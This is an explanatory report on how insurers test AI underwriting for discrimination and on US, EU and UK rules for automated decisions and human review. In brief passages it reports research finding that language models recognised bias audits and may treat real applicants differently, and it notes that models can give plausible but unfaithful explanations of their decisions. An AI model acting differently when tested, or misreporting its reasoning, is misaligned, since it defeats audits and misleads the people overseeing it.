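Outcomes can also be unequal without either kind of discrimination. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and 100 applicants in group A and 280 in group B have serious heart disease. If the insurer declines only applicants with serious heart disease, it accepts 90% of group A and 72% of group B, although it applies the same rule to everyone.

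To accept 90% of both groups, the insurer would have to insure 180 people with heart disease in group B while refusing people with the same disease in group A. If those 180 had five times normal mortality, average mortality among group B's policyholders would be:

(720 × 1 + 180 × 5) ÷ 900 = 1.8

That is 80% more deaths than the insurer priced for, and other customers would have to pay for the extra claims. But group B may have more heart disease because its members get worse medical care, and a critic could reasonably object to an insurer adding to that disadvantage. Statistics alone can't settle this. As Huang and Hooker (2026) point out in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, several common definitions of fairness can't all hold at once unless the groups have the same underlying rates, so choosing a test also involves a moral choice.

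### How to test without race data

Insurers seldom know their applicants' race, so they have to estimate it before they can compare groups. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname with their address:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ (sum of the same product over all races)

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are white and 40% are Black. Her neighbourhood is home to 1 in every 10,000 white people and 3 in every 10,000 Black people. The estimated chance that she is Black is:

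(0.4 × 3) ÷ (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 67%

A newer version, BIFSG, also uses her first name. Analysts often give each person the most likely label, so she would count as Black.

The insurer then compares acceptance rates. If it accepts 72% of one group and 90% of another, the adverse impact ratio is:

72 ÷ 90 = 0.80

US employment law has long used a ratio of 0.80 as a warning threshold, so this insurer is right at the limit. The same figures look worse when expressed as a gap of 18 percentage points, or as refusals, since the insurer refuses the first group 2.8 times as often as the second. If it accepted 96% of the first group and 99% of the second, the ratio would be 0.97, well above the threshold, but it would be refusing the first group four times as often.

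Next, the insurer checks how much of the gap legitimate risk factors explain. For prices, it can fit a regression:

ln(premium) = a + b × group + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …

The x's are factors such as age and tobacco use, and b measures the price gap between otherwise similar people. A b of 0.10 means that one group pays about 10.5% more. Huang and Hooker apply this to quoted premiums instead of estimated claims costs, because an insurer that adjusts prices to demand can charge unfair prices even if its cost model is fair.

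The result depends heavily on which factors count as legitimate. If the insurer controls for home ownership in the earlier example, the $17 gap disappears, because renters in both groups pay the same. The American Council of Life Insurers proposed in 2024 that insurers control for the model's output. This would show whether anything besides the model treats groups differently, but it would hide any disparity the model produces.

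To check whether a variable is a proxy for group membership, the analyst fits the regression with and without group membership and compares the variable's coefficients. In the example, the extra charge for renting is $42 without group membership and zero in a regression of expected claims that includes it. Home ownership therefore predicted claims only because it was correlated with group membership.

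### Errors in estimated race

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compared BIFSG labels with the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. BIFSG labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters (32%) as white. It also labelled 82,036 white voters as Black, and they made up 22% of everyone it labelled Black.

Such errors make the difference between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose an insurer accepts 90% of white applicants and 72% of Black applicants, and the labels mix up those two groups as often as they did in North Carolina. If the errors are otherwise random, the insurer will measure acceptance rates of about 88% and 76%. The measured ratio will be 0.86 instead of 0.80, and the measured gap will be 12 points instead of 18.

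The errors are not random, however, because the method tends to give people the label of the largest group in their area. It therefore mislabels Black people more often when they live in mostly white areas. Xin and colleagues matched the voters with average auto premiums for their postal area, age and gender. Using reported race, these premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters. Random labelling errors would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but the estimated labels increased it to $3.42. After controls for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with the estimated labels ($2.27) than with reported race ($1.74).

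An audit with estimated race can therefore hide a real disparity or exaggerate it. The exaggeration is probably worse in auto insurance than in life insurance, because auto prices depend on address, which the method also uses to estimate race. Xin and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold people's race data and run the comparison without showing the data to the insurer. This would avoid the errors if enough people agreed to take part.

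### Colorado's unfinished rules

Colorado has gone furthest towards making insurers run such tests. Its 2021 law also covers algorithms that only inform a person's decision, according to Mondaq's *AI And Insurance Claims*, so an insurer can't avoid the law by having an underwriter approve each case. The rules apply to external consumer data and the models that use it. This data includes credit scores, education, home ownership and shopping habits.

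The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers to keep an inventory of these data and models, watch for drift, and give people who receive an adverse decision enough information to act on it. Each insurer's board or a board committee must oversee the work. The regulation has covered life insurers since November 2023 and private auto and health insurers since October 2025.

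The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, published in September 2023, would require life insurers to estimate each applicant's race with BIFSG every year and compare approval rates by race. Insurers could control for policy type, sum insured, age, gender and tobacco use. A statistically significant gap of at least 5 percentage points would trigger further tests, as would a significant price gap of at least 5% of the average rate. The insurer would then run the two regressions described above and have to fix any external variable whose coefficient changed.

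Read literally, the draft was so strict that nearly every external variable would fail, because in real data almost every coefficient moves a little when an analyst adds race. Huang and Hooker require a change of at least 10%. But the draft was lenient in classing prescription histories, driving records and MIB data as traditional factors. The insurer of the 38-year-old described earlier would have had nothing to test unless it also used something like a credit-based score.

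The significance requirement would also have favoured small insurers. Suppose an insurer accepts 90% of 1,000 white applicants and has an underlying acceptance rate of 82% for Black applicants, of whom only 50 apply. About 70% of the time, the observed gap would not be statistically significant and the insurer would pass. Huang and Hooker would pass an insurer only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lay within the tolerance. With 50 Black applicants, the result would usually be "insufficient information", which obliges the insurer to collect more data.

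Colorado has not adopted the testing rule. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) criticised the draft rule because estimating race introduces error. In October 2025 the Colorado Division of Insurance still expected life insurers to describe their testing in reports due after that year (*Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*, 2025). It reissued the bulletin on June 10, 2026 without that deadline. Life, auto and health insurers now don't have to describe testing until the Division adopts a rule for their line of business (ResourcePro, *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*).

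### New York's circular letter

New York leaves more to the insurer. On July 11, 2024, its Department of Financial Services adopted Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which covers AI systems and external data in underwriting and pricing. Alston & Bird (2024) describe a three-step assessment that insurers must document. An insurer asks whether its system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group, then whether a legitimate, lawful and fair reason explains the effect, and then whether a less discriminatory method would meet the same need. The heart disease rule would probably fail the first step and pass the second.

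The letter lists possible measures, including the adverse impact ratio, but doesn't require any of them. It lets insurers infer race by accepted statistical methods and doesn't expect them to collect extra data for the purpose. Huang and Hooker note that it leaves open whether insurers should control for risk factors, so two insurers with identical results could report very different gaps. The letter is guidance, but in *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence and External Data* (2024), Hinshaw reads it as a signal of the department's enforcement priorities.

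New York's testing regime is in force but does not prescribe a specific test. Colorado has drafted one, but no insurer is required to run it. At the national level, the NAIC dropped a question on proxy relationships from its examination supplement.

### What audits have found

Huang and Hooker applied their tests to quotes from 34 Illinois auto insurers in 923 postal areas. Every quote was for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents. She would pay an average of $482 a year in areas where most residents were not white, 35% more than the $356 she would pay elsewhere. Average claims costs were only 12% higher in the mostly nonwhite areas.

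After controls for local claims costs and for being in Chicago, the gap ranged from $34 to $158 a year across insurers. At all 34 insurers, it exceeded a tolerance of 5% of the average premium, about $18.50. The choice of threshold changes the result for 17 of the 34, which would have passed if the 0.80 ratio had been the only test, based on the paper's confidence intervals.

The proxy test flagged 16 insurers. The usual formula flagged none because it treats the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices. But the suspected proxy was the area's claims cost, which insurers are supposed to consider. A variable can be both a real risk factor and a partial stand-in for race, and the test can't show whether an insurer should stop using it.

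These results are better evidence about the method than about any one company. They compare areas instead of people, and quotes from 2017 with claims from 2012 to 2014 for all insurers combined. An insurer's own data might explain part of its gap, as the industry argued when ProPublica first published the quotes. The quotes also predate today's AI systems.

Lenders can check their decisions against how the loans perform. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from a large US online lender. Loans to men and to Black borrowers earned less than other loans, which suggests that those borrowers got relatively favourable prices. The lender's model overestimated risk for women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. Adding race and gender to the model would have corrected both errors, but the lender left them out to comply with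 fair lending law. An insurer could similarly compare loss ratios between groups once claims had come in.

Studies disagree on whether language models discriminate unfairly. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports that several open-source models gave different loan recommendations to applicants who were identical except for a racial indicator. On average, minority applicants were less likely to be approved or got worse terms.

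In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned tests showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. They also planted artificial disparities, and their measurements rose with the size of the planted gap, so the method could detect bias. However, the models nearly always recognised an obvious audit, and they may treat real applicants differently.

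The findings may conflict partly because the tests signal race in different ways. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a review, describes work by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. It also cites evidence that the wording of a résumé can reveal a person's identity even with the name removed. An insurer whose system reads brokers' emails and doctors' notes should therefore vary more than names in its tests, and use its own documents and prompts. None of these language-model experiments involved insurance applications.

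### Biased reviewers and bulk tests

A human reviewer may notice a proxy that nobody thought to test. Suppose a life insurer's system treats a missing US prescription history as a warning sign. An underwriter who handles the referrals might see that many of these applicants are healthy people who recently moved to the US, and report that the rule penalises immigrants. A statistical test would miss this if it compared outcomes only by race.

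Reviewers can also reintroduce bias. Suppose a system accepts 80% of comparable applicants in both groups, and underwriters reconsider the rest. If they reverse 30% of the refusals in group A and 15% in group B, the final acceptance rates are 86% and 83%, a gap that testing the system alone would not reveal.

An insurer also cannot count on reviewers to correct a biased system, as the EU Policy Lab experiment showed. Huang and Hooker cite a study by Rhue in which people relied on biased emotion-recognition scores even after being told about the software's fairness problems.

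Removing people doesn't reliably remove bias either. Huang and Hooker also cite Fuster and colleagues, who found racial and ethnic price gaps at online mortgage lenders as large as those at traditional ones. In a study of microloans by Hu, Huang, Li and Lu, however, algorithms trained on biased human decisions reproduced only part of the bias, even without a fairness adjustment, and removing the bias from the training data helped further.

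The clearest advantage of a system is that an insurer can test it on many applications. Suppose an underwriter decides 1,000 applications a year, 100 of them from a minority group, and accepts 85% of that group and 90% of the others. The gap is about 1.3 standard errors, too small to distinguish from chance. If a system makes 100,000 decisions in the same proportions, the gap is about 13 standard errors. When the insurer reruns old applications to check for drift, it can also run them with only the names changed to see whether the decisions change.

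A name swap catches only some kinds of bias. The model that charged renters more would pass, because names are not among its inputs. The insurer needs the two regressions to find that fault, and it has to compare the system's original outputs with the final decisions to find the reviewers' uneven reversals.

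## What the law requires of insurers

In most of the United States, an insurer may let a system accept or refuse an applicant without anyone reading the file. In the European Union, the same decision about an individual is unlawful unless it fits one of three exceptions. Britain had the EU's rule until February 2026 and now allows most such decisions if the applicant can ask for a person to review them afterwards. In all these places the insurer is responsible for the result, and regulators increasingly want evidence that its human reviewers influence decisions.

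### Whether a system may decide alone

US state regulators set out their general position on insurers' use of AI in a model bulletin, which the NAIC (2023) adopted in December 2023. In a bulletin, a regulator explains how it interprets existing law, and Hilton points out that this one has no authority of its own. Each state chooses whether to issue it, and any penalties come from older statutes, such as those on unfair trade practices and claims handling. About 24 states had adopted it by spring 2026, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus*, and the figure was still roughly half the states in October, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*.

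The bulletin calls for a written programme to govern AI, under senior managers who answer to the board, but it doesn't reserve any decision for a person. The strength of the controls should depend on the nature of the decision, the harm it could do to consumers, how much people are involved, how well the insurer can explain it, and how much the insurer relies on outside data and models. An insurer that automatically binds cover for counter-service bakeries would therefore need stronger testing and monitoring than one whose underwriters approve each quote. The NAIC's summary of the bulletin adds that decisions about consumers should be accurate as well as lawful, but the bulletin sets no maximum error rate.

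Regulators can still examine an AI system when an insurer keeps a human underwriter involved. The American Council of Life Insurers suggested that regulators exclude algorithms that don't make autonomous decisions from their examination questions. According to minutes published by the NAIC (2026), the regulators declined because such algorithms still influence the people who decide.

Some states require a person for certain decisions, but these are mostly medical reviews, in which a health insurer judges whether a treatment is necessary.

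| Decision | Example | Who must make it under US state law |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriting | A life insurer declines an applicant | Generally no rule requires a person |
| Claims | A home insurer refuses to pay for a kitchen fire | Usually no rule requires a person, though lawmakers have proposed one |
| Medical review | A health insurer refuses to authorise an operation | In some states, a doctor or another qualified clinician |

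KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) notes that health insurers and hospitals are adopting AI without much federal intervention. States have therefore written many of the rules. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, to deny or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Texas bars automated systems from making such denials, even in part. In Arizona, a medical director must review each such denial individually and exercise independent judgement.

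These laws restrict refusals and leave insurers free to approve care automatically. A similar law for underwriting would let a system accept the bakery, but only a person could decline it. That would protect applicants where market discipline is weakest. If an insurer refused 15% of 10,000 applicants a year, people would have to read 1,500 files, and the protection would depend on how well they read them.

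A Florida bill that failed in 2025 would have required a qualified person to make every decision to deny a claim, in all lines of insurance. The National Council of Insurance Legislators, an organisation of state lawmakers, then used the bill as the basis for a model act. Four trade associations, ACLI, AHIP, APCIA and NAMIC (2025), reminded the lawmakers that the bill had failed and argued that AI would lower costs and consumers would share in the savings. Neither the Florida bill nor the medical-review laws would stop a life insurer from automatically declining the 38-year-old.

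Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a ban that applies whether or not the person objects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

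An online car insurer would probably rely on the contract exception, arguing that it can't offer cover within minutes if someone has to read each application. European data-protection authorities interpret "necessary" narrowly, so lower cost alone is a weak argument. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to make clear that a decision can qualify for the exception even if a person could have made it.

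Life insurers face a stricter rule because they use health data. If the 38-year-old applied in Paris, the insurer would need more than the contract exception. It would also need either her explicit consent or a law that allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Consent must be freely given, which is hard to show if the only alternative is to go without insurance. An insurer that relies on consent therefore has good reason to keep an underwriter for applicants who refuse it.

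None of this protects the bakery if it is a company, because the GDPR covers only data about people. A baker who trades under her own name does have these rights.

The EU's AI Act applies alongside the GDPR. It classes AI used to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. Insurers may use such AI, but the Act adds duties of testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Car, home and commercial insurance are outside this category. The duties were to begin on August 2, 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

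The Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. A rules engine that issues life policies with nobody involved could therefore fall outside the Act but still be subject to Article 22. A language model that recommends a risk class to an underwriter could be high-risk under the Act but outside Article 22, as long as the underwriter really decides.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. Insurers no longer need one of the three exceptions for most significant automated decisions, but they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use health data. The insurer needs the person's explicit consent, or the decision must serve a substantial public interest and be either necessary for a contract or allowed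 by law. UK law lists insurance underwriting among the purposes that can meet the public-interest condition, so a life insurer may be able to make these decisions without consent.

China's Personal Information Protection Law gives individuals more control on paper. Article 24 lets a person refuse a decision made solely by automated means if it has a major effect on their rights and interests, with no exception for contracts. An insurer there can start with an automated decision, but it needs someone who can take over if the applicant objects.

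### When a human signature counts

The EU and UK rules give insurers an incentive to have an underwriter sign every decision and to argue that none is solely automated. The most important ruling on this involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender was treated as making a decision, because the woman would have had to ask the lender for an explanation, and the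 lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The vendor and the insurer in the roof example could likewise each refer a complaint to the other.

A life insurer that buys a mortality score from a vendor could have the same problem. If its underwriters agreed with the score far more often after seeing it than when they judged without it, the insurer would struggle to argue that the score has little influence. If they agreed about as often either way, it could argue that they would have made nearly the same decisions without the score. The Court did not define "strongly", so no insurer can be certain whether its use of a score meets that test.

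European data-protection authorities warned in guidelines on GDPR Article 22 that companies can't avoid the article by inventing human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An underwriter who sees only the system's summary would struggle to meet that last condition, even with plenty of time.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning in 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had made the decisions, but the court treated them as automated because Uber had not shown that the staff's role was more than symbolic. An insurer would therefore need to keep evidence of what its reviewers did, since a reviewer's name on the file may not persuade a court that a person made the decision.

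Under the UK's 2025 Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. An insurer assessing this must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

US examiners have been developing similar questions. The NAIC's AI Risk Evaluation Supplement is a set of optional questionnaires about which AI systems an insurer uses, how it governs them, which ones are high-risk and what data they use. Twelve states, including California, Colorado and Florida, tested it between March and September 2026. According to the NAIC, some states used it in examinations they had already planned, and others used it as a stand-alone questionnaire.

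Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes the draft that followed the pilot and two rounds of comments. Under this draft, regulators should consider whether a reviewer has real authority to reverse, change or escalate a decision, whether overrides actually happen, whether the reviewer is qualified to judge the tool's performance, and whether the insurer can show that the review's design works.

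The underwriter who confirms 160 roof decisions a day would probably meet the requirements for authority and competence. Her employer would have trouble meeting the design requirement, because three minutes and an old photograph are not enough to spot a new roof. The draft suggests override and escalation rates as evidence, but these are ambiguous without planted errors or blind judgements. A regulator who accepted the rates alone could approve a review that catches very few errors.

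The draft also encourages examiners to ask for documents that support what managers tell them. It leaves the standard of proof to existing examination handbooks, although several commenters wanted a formal framework for evidence. Scrutiny of an insurer's reviewers could therefore range from a short conversation to a close inspection, depending on the state.

Industry groups won several changes, including one that lets regulators leave generalised linear models, rule-based systems and fixed formulas out of the inquiry. The rationale is that insurers already submit these models in rate filings. That reasoning is stronger for car insurance than for life insurance, where states generally don't approve individual rates. The exclusion is optional, and the draft treats model type as only one factor in deciding whether to look further.

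Version 7.0 dropped a separate question about AI agents from the section on high-risk models, along with the question on proxies. The guidance on human reviewers still applies to agents, but examiners may have to ask on their own initiative what an agent is allowed to do without approval. New questions cover whether the people who validate a model are independent of those who built it, and which changes to a model require fresh approval. To answer the second question, an insurer would need a way to learn about changes like the database supplier's new wiring entries.

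An earlier draft, version 5.0 from August, distinguished systems that decide without human intervention ("automation"), systems that suggest an answer ("augmentation") and systems that only provide information ("support"). It counted only the first two as having a direct consumer impact. A tool that summarises doctors' notes would fall under support and so would not be treated as having a direct impact, although a summary that leaves out a diagnosis can change an applicant's risk class.

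The EU's AI Act has a similar weakness. A system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk category, unless it profiles people. Estimating an applicant's health risk would be profiling, but copying her blood pressure into a form might not be, even though the underwriter would still depend on the tool to copy the number correctly.

The NAIC's working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the association's meeting on November 14–17, 2026. Examiners can ask many of its questions even if it is not adopted, as the pilot states did under their existing powers.

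For high-risk systems, the AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the system's supplier and the insurer that uses it. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The insurer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. None of these provisions specifically requires the insurer to measure how many of the system's errors its reviewers catch, even though knowing about automation bias doesn't reliably prevent it.

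The Act goes some way towards Ben Green's proposal that institutions justify a system before using it. A life or health insurer must first assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what the insurer will do if something goes wrong. The insurer must then notify the authority of the results. Green would also let the public reject the system.

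EIOPA issued an opinion in August 2025 on AI in the other lines of insurance. It explains how existing EU insurance law applies to AI and creates no new duties. Insurers should match their controls to the risk, document their data and models, and assign responsibility for human oversight throughout a system's life. If an insurer can't fully explain a complex model, EIOPA expects other safeguards, such as limits on the model's output or closer human oversight. An insurer that automates van insurance could therefore use a model it can't fully explain, but it would need safeguards such as firm limits on the prices the model can set.

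### What an applicant can find out

US law gives applicants more information about the data behind a decision than about the reasoning. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an insurer that declines someone or charges more because of a consumer report must notify them and name the company that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute mistakes. The Act covers credit reports and other records, such as the prescription histories that life insurers buy.

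The notice must also state that the reporting company did not make the decision and can't explain it. This is nearly the reverse of the SCHUFA ruling, which treats the company that calculates a decisive score as a decision-maker with its own duty to explain.

Some states also require insurers to give reasons for their decisions. In California, an insurer that makes an adverse underwriting decision must give the applicant the specific reasons in writing or explain how to request them. California also bars life insurers from declining someone based only on the coded information they get from MIB, though they can use a code as a reason to seek medical records and base the decision on those. An automated system that declined applicants based on an MIB code alone would break this rule each time.

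Regulators have also considered whether to write a new model law on AI, which would be binding in any state that enacted it. Materials from the NAIC's working group include calls for a consumer right to review and correct the data insurers use, as well as the industry's view that no new law is necessary.

The EU requires a fuller explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. The Court suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

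An insurer can produce such an explanation by running the application again with one answer changed. If a life insurance applicant's risk class improves when her recorded weight is reduced by eight kilograms, the insurer can tell her so. This is safer than asking a language model to explain its decision, because the model may give a plausible explanation that doesn't describe what affected the decision. The insurer should repeat the test several times, because if the model's results vary between runs, an irrelevant answer could appear to have changed the result.

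The same explanation helps brokers who want to game the system, but the Court did not make trade secrets an absolute defence. A company that wants to protect its trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests.

The AI Act will add a right to an explanation even when a person makes the final decision. If an insurer uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that seriously affects someone, that person will be able to ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. An underwriter who accepts a recommended risk class will therefore have to understand the recommendation well enough to answer, or have a colleague who does.

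In the UK, an applicant can ask for a person to intervene after an automated decision. The EU gives the same right when an insurer relies on the contract or consent exception. This right would solve part of Eric Ellsworth's "nobody's home problem", because the man with the new roof could reach someone with the power to change the result. Most US applicants have no such general right. They can complain to the state insurance regulator, but an answer may take weeks, and a home buyer may need cover within days.

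### Who answers for an error

An insurer can't transfer its legal duties to a system or a vendor. Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* reports that US regulators stressed again in August 2026 that insurers are responsible for the technologies, data and third parties they use. Insurers would still have to check vendors themselves under the proposed vendor register, according to Alston Privacy.

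Mistakes in the customer's favour can bind the insurer too. Suppose a system authorised to insure counter-service bakeries wrongly insures one with a fryer. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed its actions. The insurer would struggle to refuse a claim merely because no underwriter had approved the policy.

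The insurer may still be able to cancel the policy early, because many states let insurers cancel a new property policy for almost any lawful reason during roughly the first 60 days. If an inspection takes place in the fifth week, the insurer has time to charge for the fryer or give notice of cancellation. If the inspection doesn't happen until the fifth month, it might have to keep covering the risk until renewal.

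Repeated errors are also easier to prosecute. The NAIC's model Unfair Trade Practices Act, which many states have adopted in some form, covers conduct that is flagrant, or frequent enough to indicate a general business practice. One underwriter's misreading of a guideline may be neither, but a system that applies the same unlawful rule to 4,000 applicants looks much more like a business practice, even if nobody intended it.

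The fines are small compared with the possible savings. The model act caps the total at $100,000, or $250,000 if the insurer knew or should have known it was breaking the law, though states set their own amounts. An insurer that saves $67 on each of 4,000 bakeries saves $268,000 a year. Regulators can also suspend an insurer's licence, which is a stronger threat, and lawsuits can cost far more than fines, as the proposed class of 3 million in the Cigna case suggests.

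EU fines can be much larger. A company that breaches the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a breach of Article 22 of the GDPR, the limits are €20 million or 4%. Under the AI Act, an insurer that builds its own system, or substantially modifies one it has bought, takes on the supplier's duties as well as its own.

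Compensation for an applicant is less certain. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product from December 9, 2026, but they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not the extra premium a customer pays because of a system's error. In 2025, the Commission also withdrew a proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. The customer would have to rely mainly on data-protection law, anti-discrimination law or national insurance law.

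Britain relies more on holding individual managers accountable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each important part of an insurer's business has a named senior manager, whom regulators can penalise for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. If an underwriter has three minutes to review each roof, regulators can investigate the executive who set that workload. This answers part of Green's objection that oversight shifts blame to the reviewer.

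The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. It relies on the senior managers' regime and on the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this approach as wait-and-see. The committee asked the authority to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and who within a firm is accountable for harm.

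International supervisors have also adapted existing principles. In a July 2025 paper on supervising AI, the IAIS left responsibility with an insurer's board and senior managers, including for systems bought from others, and called for oversight in proportion to risk. The paper doesn't bind insurers, but national supervisors can use it when deciding what to expect of an insurer that gives a system more authority.

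### The dispute over federal power

The American rules could change if Congress overrides state laws on AI. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to discourage states from regulating AI. *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that six months later, states were increasingly regulating it anyway while Congress stalled.

The McCarran–Ferguson Act of 1945 gives state insurance law unusual protection in this dispute. Under it, a general federal statute does not displace a state's insurance law unless the statute specifically relates to insurance. A federal AI law that never mentioned insurance might therefore override the states' rules on hiring but leave their insurance rules in place. Congress could remove the protection by naming insurance in the law, but an executive order alone cannot. In March 2026 the NAIC formally opposed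 any federal law that would weaken this arrangement, arguing that such a law would displace examination tools the states have already built.

State governors took a similar position on November 22. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association wants the federal government to handle national and international risks and the states to govern the use of AI in fields they already oversee. Under that division, the federal government might test the language model inside an underwriting system, and a state examiner might ask what authority the insurer has given it.

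California is considering further safeguards. NewsBreak's *California Insurance Commissioner Lara Launches Statewide Effort to Establish Consumer Safeguards* reports that the state's insurance department is running a survey on responsible use of AI to inform future rules, and will hold a public online workshop on December 15, 2026. Insurers that sell nationally have reason to take part, because running one underwriting system that meets California's rules may be cheaper than keeping a separate version for the country's largest insurance market.

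## How a staged handover would work

In a staged handover, a system gains authority in steps, and each step depends on evidence from the one before. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. An app from Nolla Health scores a patient's acne from photographs and chooses a cream or gel. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), physicians review every prescription before it goes to the pharmacist in the first step, review every one afterwards in the second, and review a sample of at least 10% in the third. To advance, the app must match the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", such as a patient who doesn't qualify for the drug, and the state must approve. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the first step covers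 100 patients and the second 400.

An insurer could follow the same plan, but 100 cases would reveal little about the most serious mistakes. If 5 of the first 100 patients don't qualify, an app that misses 45% of such patients still has a 5% chance of stopping all five:

0.55⁵ ≈ 5%

### Five stages for one book of business

This illustration uses an invented insurer and invented thresholds. The insurer receives 20,000 property insurance applications a year from small businesses, and half of them become policies. About 8,000 applications are simple ones from shops, offices and counter-service bakeries with up to $1 million of property. Another 8,000 come from restaurants, workshops and other businesses with up to $2 million. The remaining 4,000 are larger or break a fixed rule, for example because a kitchen has a fryer but no fire suppression. Underwriters decide those 4,000 at every stage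 of the handover.

| Stage | What the system may do | Limits | What people check | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow running | Read files, look up data and record decisions that have no effect | No authority | A senior panel decides 400 files again | Project manager |
| 2. Recommendation | Propose a class and price | No authority | Underwriters decide every file, one in ten before seeing the proposal | The underwriter for the decision, the head of underwriting for the time allowed |
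| 3. Decision with review before binding | Decide simple cases and send quotes that are subject to review | $1 million per policy, and no cover starts before review | Every decision, against the original documents | Head of underwriting |
| 4. Decision within authority limits | Bind simple cases | $1 million per policy, $10 million per city block, $500 million since the last completed audit | 20% of decisions, within two weeks | Head of underwriting |
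| 5. Supervision by sample | Bind all but the 4,000 reserved cases | $2 million per policy, with the same two limits on total exposure | 10% of decisions, within two weeks, and all exceptions | Chief underwriting officer |

In the second stage, the system proposes a decision and an underwriter makes it. In the third, the system decides and the broker gets a quote within minutes, but an underwriter can stop it before cover starts. From then on, a senior manager answers for the result, because the reviewer controls neither the system nor the workload. The head of underwriting has this responsibility in the third and fourth stages, and the chief underwriting officer has it in the fifth.

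The block limit protects the insurer against one fire damaging many customers' property, and the $500 million limit against one mistake repeated across many policies. At 40 cents per $100, $500 million of insured property brings in $2 million of premium, so a 10% pricing error would cost at most about $200,000 before an audit could find it.

If simple cases average $400,000 of property, the system binds $1.6 billion a year in the fourth stage and takes nearly four months to reach the limit. If the other cases average $1 million, it binds $5.6 billion a year in the fifth stage and reaches the limit in about a month. At that rate, the insurer has to complete its audits every month or the system stops binding.

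### Evidence for moving forward or back

| Stage | Evidence needed to advance | What sends the system back a stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three months without a missed fixed rule, and a panel that prefers the system's decisions at least as often as the underwriters' | A material change to the system restarts the test |
| 2 | Six months in which underwriters catch at least 75% of planted errors, and no unexplained gaps between groups of applicants | A missed fixed rule, or underwriters who mostly defer to the proposal |
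| 3 | 2,000 decisions, of which reviewers correct the class or price in fewer than 2% | A missed fixed rule, or corrections above 4% in any month |
| 4 | A year of audits, average prices within 3% of a blind panel's, and claims less than 20% above expectations | A missed fixed rule, two serious errors with the same cause, or an unexplained 3% change in average premium |
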